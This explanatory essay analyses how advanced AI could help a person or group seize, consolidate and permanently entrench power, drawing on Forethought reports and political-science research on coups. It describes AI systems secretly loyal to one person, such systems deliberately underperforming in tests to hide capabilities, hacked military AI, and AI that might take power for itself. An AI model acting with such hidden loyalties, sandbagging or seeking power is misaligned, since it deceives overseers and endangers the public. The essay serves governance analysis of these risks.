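# Seizing, Securing and Permanently Entrenching Power with AI

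## The three phases and what separates them

One concern in AI governance is that a person or small group in command of advanced AI could gain control of a state, or of the world, and never lose it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, describes how this might happen. A coup leader could replace all human helpers, including close allies, with loyal AI systems. If the coup took place in the country that leads in AI, the leader could then extend control to the rest of the world. AI systems could preserve and pursue the leader's goals far into the future.

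That story contains three separate tasks, and a ruler can succeed at one and fail at the next. *Seizure* takes power from the people who hold it. *Consolidation* stops living rivals from taking it back. *Entrenchment* makes it last beyond the ruler's lifetime and against challengers who do not exist yet. The distinction matters because people often treat evidence about one task as evidence about another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes from AI to catastrophe, warns, for example, that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone arguing for that outcome must also explain why the available means of correction fail.

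No one is known to have used AI to seize a state. In April 2025 Forethought judged existing systems too limited to help significantly with a coup, and it based its scenarios on AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. Models have improved considerably since then, so that judgement may no longer hold.

### Opponents and tests

Seizure means gaining control of the main instruments of force and government in a state or the world, whether by a coup, by dismantling legal checks or by outside force. The opponents are the current government, its commanders, and the courts and legislature that can overrule it. Seizure is complete when soldiers, police and ministries obey the newcomer instead of those who held power before.

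Consolidation means removing the ability of existing rivals to reverse the seizure. These rivals include the armed forces, the public, other states and the new ruler's own allies. A general who could remove the ruler but prefers not to still counts as a rival. Consolidation is complete when the strongest coalition that living rivals could plausibly form would fail if it tried to reverse the seizure. A lack of protest is weak evidence of this, since people may be waiting for a better moment. A failed coup, or a purge of powerful ministers that nobody resists, is better evidence.

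Entrenchment means making rule last indefinitely, past the ruler's natural lifespan and against rivals who do not yet exist. The threats in this phase are mostly the ruler's death, a successor with other ideas, and drift, rather than deliberate opposition. Drift is gradual change in the goals of rulers and institutions, and it can undo a regime that nobody attacks. Past survival cannot show that entrenchment is complete, because a regime that has lasted five hundred years may still fall in the next ten. The only workable test of completion is a forecast that the rule will very probably last as long as the society it governs.

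Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) lists four things that have destabilised states: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies or social changes that favour new values, and internal rebellion. Death and changing values are clearly matters of entrenchment. Intervention and rebellion are matters of consolidation when the threat already exists, such as a neighbouring army, and of entrenchment when it might arise later, such as an army that some future state raises in eighty years.

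The boundaries of the seizure phase are also blurred. Unlike a military coup, a gradual takeover by an elected leader may have no clear date. In one scenario from Forethought, a head of state with exclusive access to a vast AI workforce wins elections by landslides, watches the population and prosecutes opponents selectively. He then invokes emergency powers after his own systems carry out a cyberattack, which he blames on a foreign power. He dissolves the legislature last, when nobody can resist. He has therefore disabled his rivals before the seizure is formally complete, which reverses the usual order.

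The phases also overlap because of the ruler's own supporters. Taking and holding power have both required many people's cooperation, including that of what the LessWrong essay *Extreme power concentration* describes as soldiers who could refuse and officials who could slow-walk. These essential supporters, whose cooperation the ruler needs to stay in power, make the seizure possible and are immediately afterward the people best placed to reverse it. If a group took power together, one member may then take it from the rest, which political scientists call personalization, so a regime can be secure even when none of its leaders is.

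The LessWrong essay sorts the dangers by source of power rather than by phase, using the sociologist Michael Mann's division into ideological, economic, military and political power. That scheme is better for explaining where a ruler's strength comes from, but less useful for judging when a takeover becomes irreversible, because an army or a fortune can be used in any phase.

### The Soviet Union, 1917 to 1991

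The founders of the Soviet Union succeeded at seizure and consolidation, but the state they built still fell. On 7 November 1917 the Bolshevik party overthrew Russia's Provisional Government in Petrograd, then the capital. The Bolsheviks had 20,000 to 30,000 Red Guards and about 10,000 sailors, against at most about 2,000 government defenders. Judged by whose orders soldiers and officials obeyed, they had seized only the city. In the election to a Constituent Assembly later that month they won 183 of 767 seats, against 324 for the Socialist Revolutionaries, and in January 1918 they dissolved the Assembly a day after it met. Rival governments formed at Ufa and Omsk in 1918, and another held out in the Far East into the early 1920s.

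The Bolsheviks completed their seizure of power across the country by winning a civil war, which also destroyed the rivals who might have reversed it. They also shed their allies, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, who sat in Lenin's government only until 1918. From 1921 the Bolsheviks were the sole legal party, and soon afterwards no organised group inside the country had a realistic prospect of removing them.

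The party consolidated its power years before Joseph Stalin, or anyone else within it, secured power for himself. Stalin became general secretary in 1922, and after Lenin's death in January 1924 he shared the leadership with Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev. *The USSR Oligarchy or Dictatorship*, a scholarly article on the Soviet leadership, stresses that a party boss could move only slowly against colleagues, because dismissing anyone was an open act of aggression that made the others feel unsafe. For years Stalin had to tolerate people he disliked, and Leon Trotsky kept his seat on the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, until October 1926. Stalin had prevailed by the late 1920s. The defendants in the Moscow show trials of 1936 to 1938 included veteran Bolsheviks who had once been his equals or superiors.

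Stalin consolidated his power and no rival removed him, but his rule still ended when he died in office on 5 March 1953. Nikita Khrushchev won the power struggle that followed. Bohdan Bociurkiw, who compared that struggle with the one after Lenin's death, considered the way power passes to a successor one of the main factors in the stability of any political system. The regime survived both successions and lasted until December 1991, 38 years after Stalin's death and 74 years after the seizure of power in Petrograd.

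Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report that the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. He also holds that Soviet party members lost faith in the system when they saw richer and happier societies abroad. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, from Caplan's newsletter, a reader named John Alcorn summarises the wider thesis that totalitarian regimes could last indefinitely, or at least much longer than they do, if successors repressed people as ruthlessly as the founders did. In his summary, rulers after Stalin lost their nerve, and the process ended with Mikhail Gorbachev. Alcorn then asks why successors so often lose their nerve. Without an answer, the thesis mostly redescribes the collapse instead of explaining it.

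A single case cannot show how much succession mattered compared with economic trouble or foreign competition. But Gorbachev was born in 1931, after Stalin had defeated his colleagues, so no purge of the 1920s could have reached him.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AI to imitate him very closely, and had then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill argues that such a regime could persist indefinitely if no outside power interfered. It would no longer be threatened by the leader's death, a succession or disloyal colleagues. Foreign states would remain, though the copies would presumably not lose faith in the regime if they learned that neighbouring countries were richer.

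### The arithmetic of permanent rule

The chance that one attempt ends in permanent rule is a product of three chances:

P(permanent rule) = P(seizure) × P(consolidation | seizure) × P(entrenchment | consolidation)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the probability of consolidation once seizure has succeeded, and the third is the probability of entrenchment once both have. To use invented figures, if seizure has a 20% chance, consolidation a 50% chance after seizure, and entrenchment a 5% chance after consolidation, the chance of permanent rule is only 0.5%, or one in 200.

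That figure describes a single attempt. If a hundred people made independent attempts with the same odds, the chance of at least one success would be about 39%. Similarly, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a society with any fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state should be expected to end up in one eventually.

The three factors may also be correlated. AI systems with singular loyalty, meaning obedience to one person or small group above the law and every other authority, could carry out a coup and then replace the allies who helped with it, so they would raise the chances of both seizure and consolidation. Anyone who holds that seizing power with advanced AI settles who rules forever is claiming that the second and third factors are close to one.

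The entrenchment term needs a measure of time. Let the hazard rate h be the chance that a ruler or regime still in power falls in a given year. If h stays constant, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T, which for small h is close to

S(T) = e^(−hT)

where e is about 2.718. The average time in power is 1/h years.

A regime with a constant hazard of 7% a year, a figure invented for illustration, would last about 14 years on average, and its chance of lasting 100 years would be e^(−7), or about 0.09%. Halving the hazard would raise the average only to 29 years and the chance of lasting a century to 3%. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the hazard h would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.07% a year (from e^(−1000h) = 1/2). Better policing and a larger bodyguard might achieve part of that reduction, but achieving all of it would mean eliminating nearly every way in which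 regimes have ended.

Separate dangers add up within h, so removing one leaves the rest. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. On that estimate, most of a dictator's hazard comes from other people. Caplan's emphasis on succession can also be right, because his claim concerns what changed the ideology of regimes that survived their dictators, while Sandberg's figure concerns how long a dictator keeps office. A cure for ageing could therefore do little to keep the typical dictator in power but much to keep a regime like the Soviet one, where the leader had already dealt with his rivals, from changing.

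A constant hazard also rules out permanent rule, because e^(−hT) approaches zero as T grows, however small h is. Permanence requires a hazard that keeps falling, and falls fast enough. This could happen through what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, in which leaders who will very probably hold power for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40. If "very probably" means 95% in each period (again an invented figure), the chance of surviving seven periods, or 1,270 years, is about 70%. If the hazard had stayed at the level of the first decade, the chance of lasting that long would be roughly 0.15%.

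This is where consolidation overlaps with entrenchment. When the last rival gives up, a ruler needs only enough security to work on the next few decades, not a plan for the next thousand years. The arithmetic doesn't show how low the hazard must start or whether anything could reduce it that quickly, and both questions remain open.

### AGI and the meaning of lock-in

Most arguments that rule could become permanent assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define as AI that matches or beats any given person at every task, in both quality and cost. Their argument requires only roughly human-level ability, not superintelligence. Such systems could do the work of a ruler's essential supporters. They would not age, and copies in many places would protect them against accident and assassination. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution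 built on AGI could pursue a chosen set of goals for at least millions of years once it had uncontested economic and military power. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

Writers in the same literature call the closing-off of the future "lock-in", but they disagree on what the word means. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, one of which is an unrecoverable dystopia with civilisation intact. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote him as defining lock-in as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change".

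Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by predictability instead. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having any real probability. The probabilities are those an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching the histories of millions of similar civilisations.

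The choice of definition matters for a ruler who could change course but will not. A dictator with a perfectly loyal army of machines and no intention of ever holding an election could still hold one tomorrow. Whether his rule is almost impossible to change depends on whose options count, since only he could easily change it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid Ord's definition because it requires deciding which options each actor really has, which is hard to settle for an AI system built to dislike certain changes. MacAskill agrees that an inability to escape is the wrong criterion, and he counts rulers who keep choosing the same course among the central cases of lock-in. On the predictive definition, the dictator's rule is locked in once a well-informed observer could be almost certain that he won't change his mind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that this definition does not separate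 a rash decision to fix one person's first ideas from the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to an objection.

Sources also differ on how long lock-in must last. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in most important century lock-in* lists "who is in power" among the things that could be fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. *What Is Lock-In?*, by Formation Research, a group that works on lock-in, requires only that a feature stay stable for a long time within reasonable error bounds. Its examples of lock-in by humans alone include the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini, but these show consolidation at most, and Hitler's lasted twelve years. The group knew of no concrete example of AI-enabled lock-in.

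Lock-in on the predictive definition can also happen without entrenchment. Human extinction is a lock-in that leaves nobody in power. MacAskill gives a political example in which either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrives. The form of government might change dramatically in later years, but which country won could still affect how the long run turned out. Similarly, a seizure of power could lock in part of the future even if the person who seized it lost it within twenty years.

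## How power is seized and what AI adds

A plotter's dependence on other people is clearest in a military coup, in which part of the armed forces tries to remove the government by force or the threat of force. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied why some coups succeed and others fail, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

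### A coup as a coordination game

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Officers want to avoid a bloodbath inside their own army, and they want to end up on the winning side. Singh also tested the ideas that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, and that the more popular side wins, as in an election, and found both inadequate. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most of the people he interviewed said that they chose the side that looked more likely to win, for their own sake and for their soldiers', and that their political beliefs had little to do with it.

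A simple model shows why expectations can outweigh an officer's politics. Let p be his estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds, C the cost to him of joining a coup that fails, and D the cost of resisting one that succeeds. His own choice will rarely decide the outcome, so his liking for either side drops out of the sum. He joins if

p × D > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + D)

Suppose, for illustration, that C is three times D because failed plotters face execution while officers who resisted a successful coup merely lose their posts. An officer then joins only if he thinks the coup has more than a 75% chance of succeeding. Since every officer is guessing what the others will do, a government that most soldiers hate may survive, or a coup that most of them dislike may succeed, because each expects the rest to support it.

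Plotters therefore have to change what officers expect. Singh calls this "making a fact", which a review in Australian Outlook explains as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined. This is why plotters so often seize the main radio station. They announce a victory modest enough to be believable, troops at key buildings make it look true, and every hour without open resistance makes it more convincing. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains how a tenth of an army can win this way. The rest may prefer the old government, but nobody dares to move first if they don't know that their colleagues agree.

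Australian Outlook notes a high correlation between coup plotters' rank and their success. This is presumably because officers more readily believe a general who claims to have the army behind him. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found in *Coup leaders* that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, that high-ranking officers were the largest group among the leaders, and that civilians led few.

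### Success rates and the seven-day rule

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then became rarer, but 12 of the 18 from 2003 to 2010 succeeded.

Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours, so their success rate of about one half applies only to people who had already made a visible move, not to everyone who wants to stage a coup. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, a working paper in economics, argues that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. On that view, the success rate reflects the odds plotters require before they act, and is a poor measure of how vulnerable governments are. If Capozza is right, tools that made coups easier would mainly increase the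 number of attempts, and the share that succeeded might hardly change.

Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup also limits what their data can show about AI. They count only illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. They exclude takeovers by foreign armies and 52 events in which the chief executive himself seized extra powers. A president who dismantles the checks on his office would not appear in their data, and neither would the head of an AI company who overthrew a government from outside the state. The historical success rate of 49.7% therefore can't be used to estimate how often either would succeed.

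An attempt counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne call somewhat arbitrary. It excludes cases such as the Soviet plotters of 1991, who deposed Gorbachev for only three days. But it is a very weak test of consolidation. By the survival formula given earlier, a junta that would last 30 days on average has a probability of e^(−7/30), or about 79%, of passing it.

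Some successful coups did not aim at lasting rule. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 held elections and barred members of the military from running. In Ghana, Davidson recalls on AXRP, widespread discontent led one group of military rulers to hand power back. Niger had four successful coups between independence in 1960 and 2023, and according to Janes the army returned the country to civilian government each time.

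General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who took power in Niger in 2023, was still in power on 29 August 2026 when soldiers from his own army attacked the presidential palace, the national broadcaster and the airport in the capital. *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (Egmont Institute, 2026) identifies these as the usual targets of coups in the region. In *Niger's failed coup is a warning to the Sahel's military rulers* (The Conversation, 2026), a scholar of coups describes the fighting as the most significant challenge to the regime since it took power. The junta had met the seven-day standard three years earlier, but rivals inside its own forces could still try to reverse the seizure. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) argues that hostile reactions at home and abroad also shorten the life of regimes born in coups.

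### Three risk factors

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups that AI could remove the need to persuade soldiers. They assume AI that outperforms top human experts even when using the same amount of computation, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought estimates that if the AI were as efficient as the human brain, an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each thinking far faster than a person.

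If everyone had such systems, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because others could use theirs to stop it. The danger depends on who the systems obey and who can use them. Forethought identifies three risk factors.

Singular loyalty, in which AI systems obey one person above the law, could arise without any plan for a coup. Heads of state and company directors have ordinary reasons to want obedient staff and the authority to ask for them. Designers also have to make hard decisions about what a system should do when an order may be illegal or two authorities disagree about the constitution. In one of the report's examples, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first. During a war scare, few people might insist on settling the question before the robots go into service.

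A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it while it works for someone else. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed, because the work took many skilled people and the resulting deception was crude. Automated AI research could change that. A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. This might have gone on for several generations by the time a military tested the systems it bought.

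The last factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Rising costs, faster progress by whoever first automates AI research, or a government decision to merge projects could leave only one or a few developers at the frontier. Within each developer, security rules could restrict the strongest systems to a few people, and automation could replace the researchers who now need to use them. Those few people might also hide how capable their systems are, since a system secretly loyal to them could deliberately do badly in tests.

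The factors reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI researchers can more easily hide loyalties in AI systems that nobody else can find, and a secretly loyal system can give good advice to the person it serves and bad advice to that person's opponents.

### Routes to power

Forethought describes four routes that use military AI and two that resemble older kinds of takeover. The routes differ in which people the plotter can do without, and therefore in what he still lacks after seizing power.

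The simplest route to a coup is through a flawed command structure. If the army's machines obey the head of state even when his orders are illegal, he can order a coup through the normal chain of command. He no longer needs soldiers who will arrest legislators or fire on fellow citizens, though he must still deal with any units that have human crews. He also needs people to staff the ministries, collect taxes and keep the economy running, unless machines already do that work.

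A plotter with no military authority would need machines that are secretly loyal to him. In the report's scenario, the director of a national AI project orders combat robots to surround the White House, and the generals discover they cannot overrule him. He needs no accomplices in the army, and none in his own laboratory once AI systems do the research. But the next day he has no recognised claim to office, and officials are not used to obeying him. The coup also exposes the machines' hidden loyalties, so anyone who still controls systems without them knows what to look for.

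An attacker can hack military machines without having the right to command them or any part in building them. Most attackers could never break into enough separate systems at once. However, if one AI project designed most of a country's military machines in a hurry, many of them might share the same weaknesses, and an attacker could disable some and take over others. The attacker would then not need the cooperation of troops or manufacturers. This control may not last, because engineers can repair the flaws or shut the machines down, so the attacker has to turn a brief advantage into more durable power. In Forethought's scenario, the hacker is a president, who can fall back on the powers of the office.

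The fourth military route, a secret build-up of force, is the only one that doesn't require the state to have deployed autonomous weapons first. Private armies have been slow to raise and hard to hide because they need so many workers, any of whom might talk. A company with automated laboratories and factories could do without most of those workers. In the report's example, a government tries to break up a hugely rich AI company, and its chief executive switches his robot workforce to making weapons, so he doesn't need soldiers, engineers or factory workers. But he has no authority over the state's own army, and unless its commanders stand aside, the result is a civil war.

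AI could also help with an ordinary military coup. The report describes a scenario in which officers rely on one AI system for strategic advice. A few of them hack it and use it to tell all the others at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This serves the same purpose as Singh's radio station and may work better, because each officer trusts the system's advice. The plotters no longer need to win their colleagues over, but they still need them to obey. The next day those colleagues can compare notes, and if they discover that the support was invented, they could start to expect the coup to fail and stop obeying.

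The other conventional route is an elected leader's gradual takeover. On AXRP, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example. It was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century but had become authoritarian by 2020. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully, including against selected opponents. AI systems loyal to the leader could replace the officials who now refuse or report improper orders, even in bodies such as electoral commissions. Forethought adds that a state funded by taxes on AI companies might depend less on its citizens, as many oil states do.

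This leader already holds office, so he has less left to secure after a takeover than anyone else who might seize power. But he may still lack an armed force that would act against a defiant court or a huge crowd. Davidson regards automated forces as a serious new weakness because he thinks American soldiers are too attached to the constitution to give a president much help in a takeover. He considers mature democracies well protected against military coups but less so against takeovers by their own leaders, even without AI.

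### How close current systems are

Cyber offence and persuasion are probably the areas where AI systems of late 2026 come closest to the assumed abilities. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Developers have built stronger models since. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

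These results are still far from showing that an AI system could carry out a coup. Persuading individuals to donate is a different task from winning national elections by landslides or convincing an officer corps that a battle is over. A system that can break into civilian software may not be able to take control of many military networks at once and hold them. Neither evaluation tested weapons design or planning that must survive months of resistance from capable opponents.

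Physical automation is further behind. No army has replaced its soldiers with autonomous machines, so nobody can yet seize power by commanding such a force, building secret loyalties into it or hacking it. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might bring below $1, but acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

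The two conventional routes are therefore the closest to feasible, and they also replace the fewest people. That could change quickly. Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, the missing abilities might all appear at around the same time.

### Objections

Armies are cautious about what they buy, and generals have good reason to distrust machines that might turn on them. Forethought argues that competition between states will push armies to automate anyway, especially if AI researchers speed up weapons development, and that worries about coups will be easy to dismiss as speculative. It also notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a partly automated army could be enough for one.

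A few battalions have won because the rest of the army stood aside, which weakens the point about battalions. If the rest are people, the plotter still has to convince them that he has won, as in Singh's game. A force of machines may frighten them into believing it, but their choice still matters. Davidson suggests on AXRP that 10% of an automated force might suffice if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The outcome would then depend heavily on what designers had told the majority to do when authorities disagree. Machines designed to wait until the situation was clear would help whoever moved first, even though that design sounds safe.

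Several companies now compete to build the most capable AI, and their rivalry might prevent any one of them from getting far enough ahead to seize power. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, but it expects the number of leading developers to shrink. It also argues that the leader could widen a temporary advantage by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. Rivalry hinders secret loyalties and exclusive access, since competitors could inspect each other's systems and match each other's abilities, but it offers little protection against a head of state who asks every supplier for machines that obey him.

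Defenders will have AI too. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Mythos to selected companies that run important infrastructure, so that they could find and repair their own weaknesses first. That supports the objection on hacking, although it also left one private company to choose who received the protection. Forethought concedes that methods for detecting hidden loyalties will improve along with methods for hiding them, but argues that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and less access to the training data and the inner workings of its models. The strength of that argument depends mostly on the size of the leader's advantage, which nobody can yet estimate well.

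The plotter's own AI systems might also have hidden aims. Forethought accepts that such systems could help him seize power and later take it for themselves. This possibility makes a coup riskier for him, but it would deter him only if he suspected it beforehand.

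## How a new ruler secures power against rivals

A ruler who has just taken control of a state has most to fear from the people who work for him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined every authoritarian leader who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by non-constitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could clearly establish how 303 of these 316 leaders fell. Regime insiders, from the inner circle, the government or the security forces, removed 205 of the 303 (68%). Popular uprisings removed 32 (11%), and 30 (10%) stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20 (7%), and foreign intervention removed 16 (5%).

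Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups, whether or not soldiers took part. His count therefore includes both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Khrushchev in 1964 and the officers' coup against Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966. Insiders remain the main danger even when he excludes leaders who lasted less than a year.

These are shares of falls, so they don't show how likely any ruler was to fall. Uprisings may also be a small share because rulers put so much effort into preventing them. And insiders often decide whether an uprising succeeds, so the 68% probably understates how much rulers depend on their own forces. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere, and a crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He ordered the security forces to disperse it, but protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force,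 and within three days he was under arrest. Soldiers executed him and his wife after a summary military trial. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) builds a theory around this kind of betrayal, in which an army declines to defend its ruler.

### The first years in power

New rulers are more likely to lose power than established ones. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, estimated that African leaders since independence faced about a 17% risk of losing power in their first year, and about half that in their tenth. If the risk fell evenly between those points, only about one leader in four would complete ten years. Bienen and van de Walle (1989), in *Time and Power in Africa*, had already found that the risk declined with time, and that the best predictor of whether a leader would lose power was how long he had ruled so far.

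Rulers may become safer over time by removing rivals and placing loyal people in important posts. But the average risk of losing power can also fall without any ruler becoming safer, because the most vulnerable rulers tend to fall first. Suppose half of a group of new rulers have a 25% chance of losing power each year and the other half have a 5% chance. The average in the first year is 15%. Ten years later, most of the vulnerable rulers have fallen and the average among the survivors is about 7%, though each survivor's risk has not changed. Francois and colleagues warn that pooling unlike cases can have this effect. Bienen and van de Walle found that the characteristics of countries and leaders made little difference to the decline, which is some evidence that rulers do become safer, but they could only test the characteristics they had measured.

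Leaders who took power irregularly, for example through a coup, have more often lost it irregularly too. According to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, 158 of the 308 leaders who took power irregularly between 1945 and 2015 (51%) also left irregularly, compared with 14.5% of the 1,472 who entered by regular means. Countries where leaders take power irregularly may be unstable for other reasons, so the seizure itself may not explain the whole difference.

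Sudduth (2016) argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that few members of the elite are willing to challenge a new ruler just after a successful coup, so he can dismiss rivals who would fight back later. This contradicts the common view that the threat of another coup is highest at that point. In Sudduth's model, rivals compare their chance of a successful coup now with their chance after a purge. Suppose they have a 30% chance today, which would recover to 60% if the ruler left them alone. A purge that halves their future chance to 30% gives them no reason to strike first, because their chance is the same now as it would be later. If their chance were already 60%, the same purge would provoke a coup. President Milton Obote of Uganda moved against his army commander, Idi Amin, while Amin still had the support of most of the army, and Amin overthrew him in 1971.

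Sudduth tested the theory on purges of the military under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, and reports strong support for it. This result is compatible with a high risk of losing power in the first year, because the African figures cover every way of losing power, and Francois and colleagues attribute the fragility of new regimes partly to foreign intervention and shifts in alliances.

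### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs an army to protect him from foreign armies, rebels and crowds, but an army strong enough to do that is also strong enough to remove him. If he keeps it weak to avoid a coup, he is exposed to those other threats. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) describes this as one of the oldest problems of government.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that this familiar version overlooks something. A general who overthrows the ruler also inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, let q be the chance that a coup succeeds and s the chance that the army then defeats the outside threat. Let b be the value to the general of his present position, on a scale where ruling the country is worth 1 and death or prison is worth 0, and let k be the cost of attempting a coup. A loyal general can expect s × b, and a disloyal one can expect s × q − k. A coup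 is worthwhile only if

s × (q − b) > k

Suppose b is 0.5, k is 0.1, and the army is four times as strong as the ruler's own guard. In the model, a coup then has an 80% chance of success. If the outside enemy has a quarter of the army's strength, s is also 80%, the left side is 0.24, and the general rebels. If the enemy is three times as strong as the army, s falls to 25% and the left side to 0.075. The general then stays loyal, because even if he took over the country, he would probably lose it to the enemy.

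McMahon and Slantchev cite some evidence for this. Piplani and Talmadge found that coups are less likely when a country is at war, and Arbatli and Arbatli found the same for crises.

A ruler is in danger when he doesn't know how serious a threat is, and his generals often know more about the enemy than he does. If he builds an army to meet a grave threat and the generals know that the threat is small, he has armed people with little reason to stay loyal. If he expects a small threat and is wrong, his army will be loyal but too weak to save him. McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler who knew the size of the threat could always keep the army loyal by granting it privileges and limiting its strength, although the limits might make it worse at fighting.

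Paine is more pessimistic about competent armies because they often survive a change of regime intact. Their officers may therefore have little reason to defend a ruler against an uprising, even if they would never stage a coup themselves. He argues that a competent army is reliably loyal only when the opposition is radical enough to threaten the whole elite.

### Coup-proofing and its cost

Rulers try to escape the dilemma through coup-proofing, which means organising their forces to make coups harder to carry out. One common method is counterbalancing, in which the ruler maintains a force outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard or militarised police. The method may have downsides, but coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who use it, according to *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, a Duck of Minerva article about the political scientist Erica De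 Bruin's book on the subject.

Singh's coordination game suggests why a guard separate from the army helps protect a ruler. Plotters in the army must persuade a second organisation that they have already won, and it may have its own commanders and barracks and a grudge against the army. In the numerical example above, tripling the guard's strength would reduce the chance of a successful coup from 80% to 57%, and the general would no longer rebel even against a weak enemy. But a guard that strong could also threaten the ruler, so he has to watch both the guard and the army.

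Rulers also control who gets important posts. Saddam Hussein recruited heavily from his own Sunni Arab minority for Iraq's security services. Others dismiss officials before they become dangerous. Francois and colleagues found that in fifteen African countries, a minister's risk of dismissal typically rose by about half between his first and fifth years under the same leader, while the leader's own risk of losing power was falling. They argue that ministers gradually build the contacts needed for a coup, and that leaders remove them before they have enough. In some countries the risk then fell for ministers who lasted longer. By then a minister may prefer a safe post under a secure ruler to the chance of running a fragile regime of his own.

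These precautions can make governments and armies less effective. Francois and colleagues argue that leaders' fear for their own survival explains much of the incompetence of African governments. Scholars have often argued that military officers chosen for loyalty fight badly, and some think rulers deliberately choose less able ones. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers do this. They argue that competence costs the ruler nothing, while weapons and soldiers are expensive, so he would do better to give an able general a smaller army than to give an incompetent general a large one.

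That is a good objection to hiring incompetents, but coup-proofing still leaves the ruler with a weaker army than he could have had. Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military* describes a similar choice between a personally loyal army and a professional one that is better at repressing opponents from outside the regime. Counterbalancing probably weakens the army further in wartime, since forces that exist to block each other will find it hard to share plans and fight together.

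### Replacing the guards with machines

An army of obedient machines would let a ruler avoid this trade-off. He could strengthen it as much as he liked without making himself less safe, and choose its commanders for ability alone. Forethought argues that AI workers could also defeat strikes and civil disobedience after a coup, since the new ruler would no longer depend on the strikers' labour.

Svolik's figures give a rough idea of how much obedience might protect a ruler. Suppose a ruler has a 9% chance each year of losing power unconstitutionally (a number chosen only for illustration), and the causes divide in the proportions Svolik found. Removing every threat from insiders would cut that chance to about 2.9% and raise the average time until such a fall from 11 years to 34. If machines also put down every uprising and protest, only assassination and foreign intervention would remain.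 The yearly chance would then be about 1.1% and the average time more than 90 years, longer than the ruler is likely to live. This is a best case for the ruler, because it assumes perfect obedience and no new dangers from the machines.

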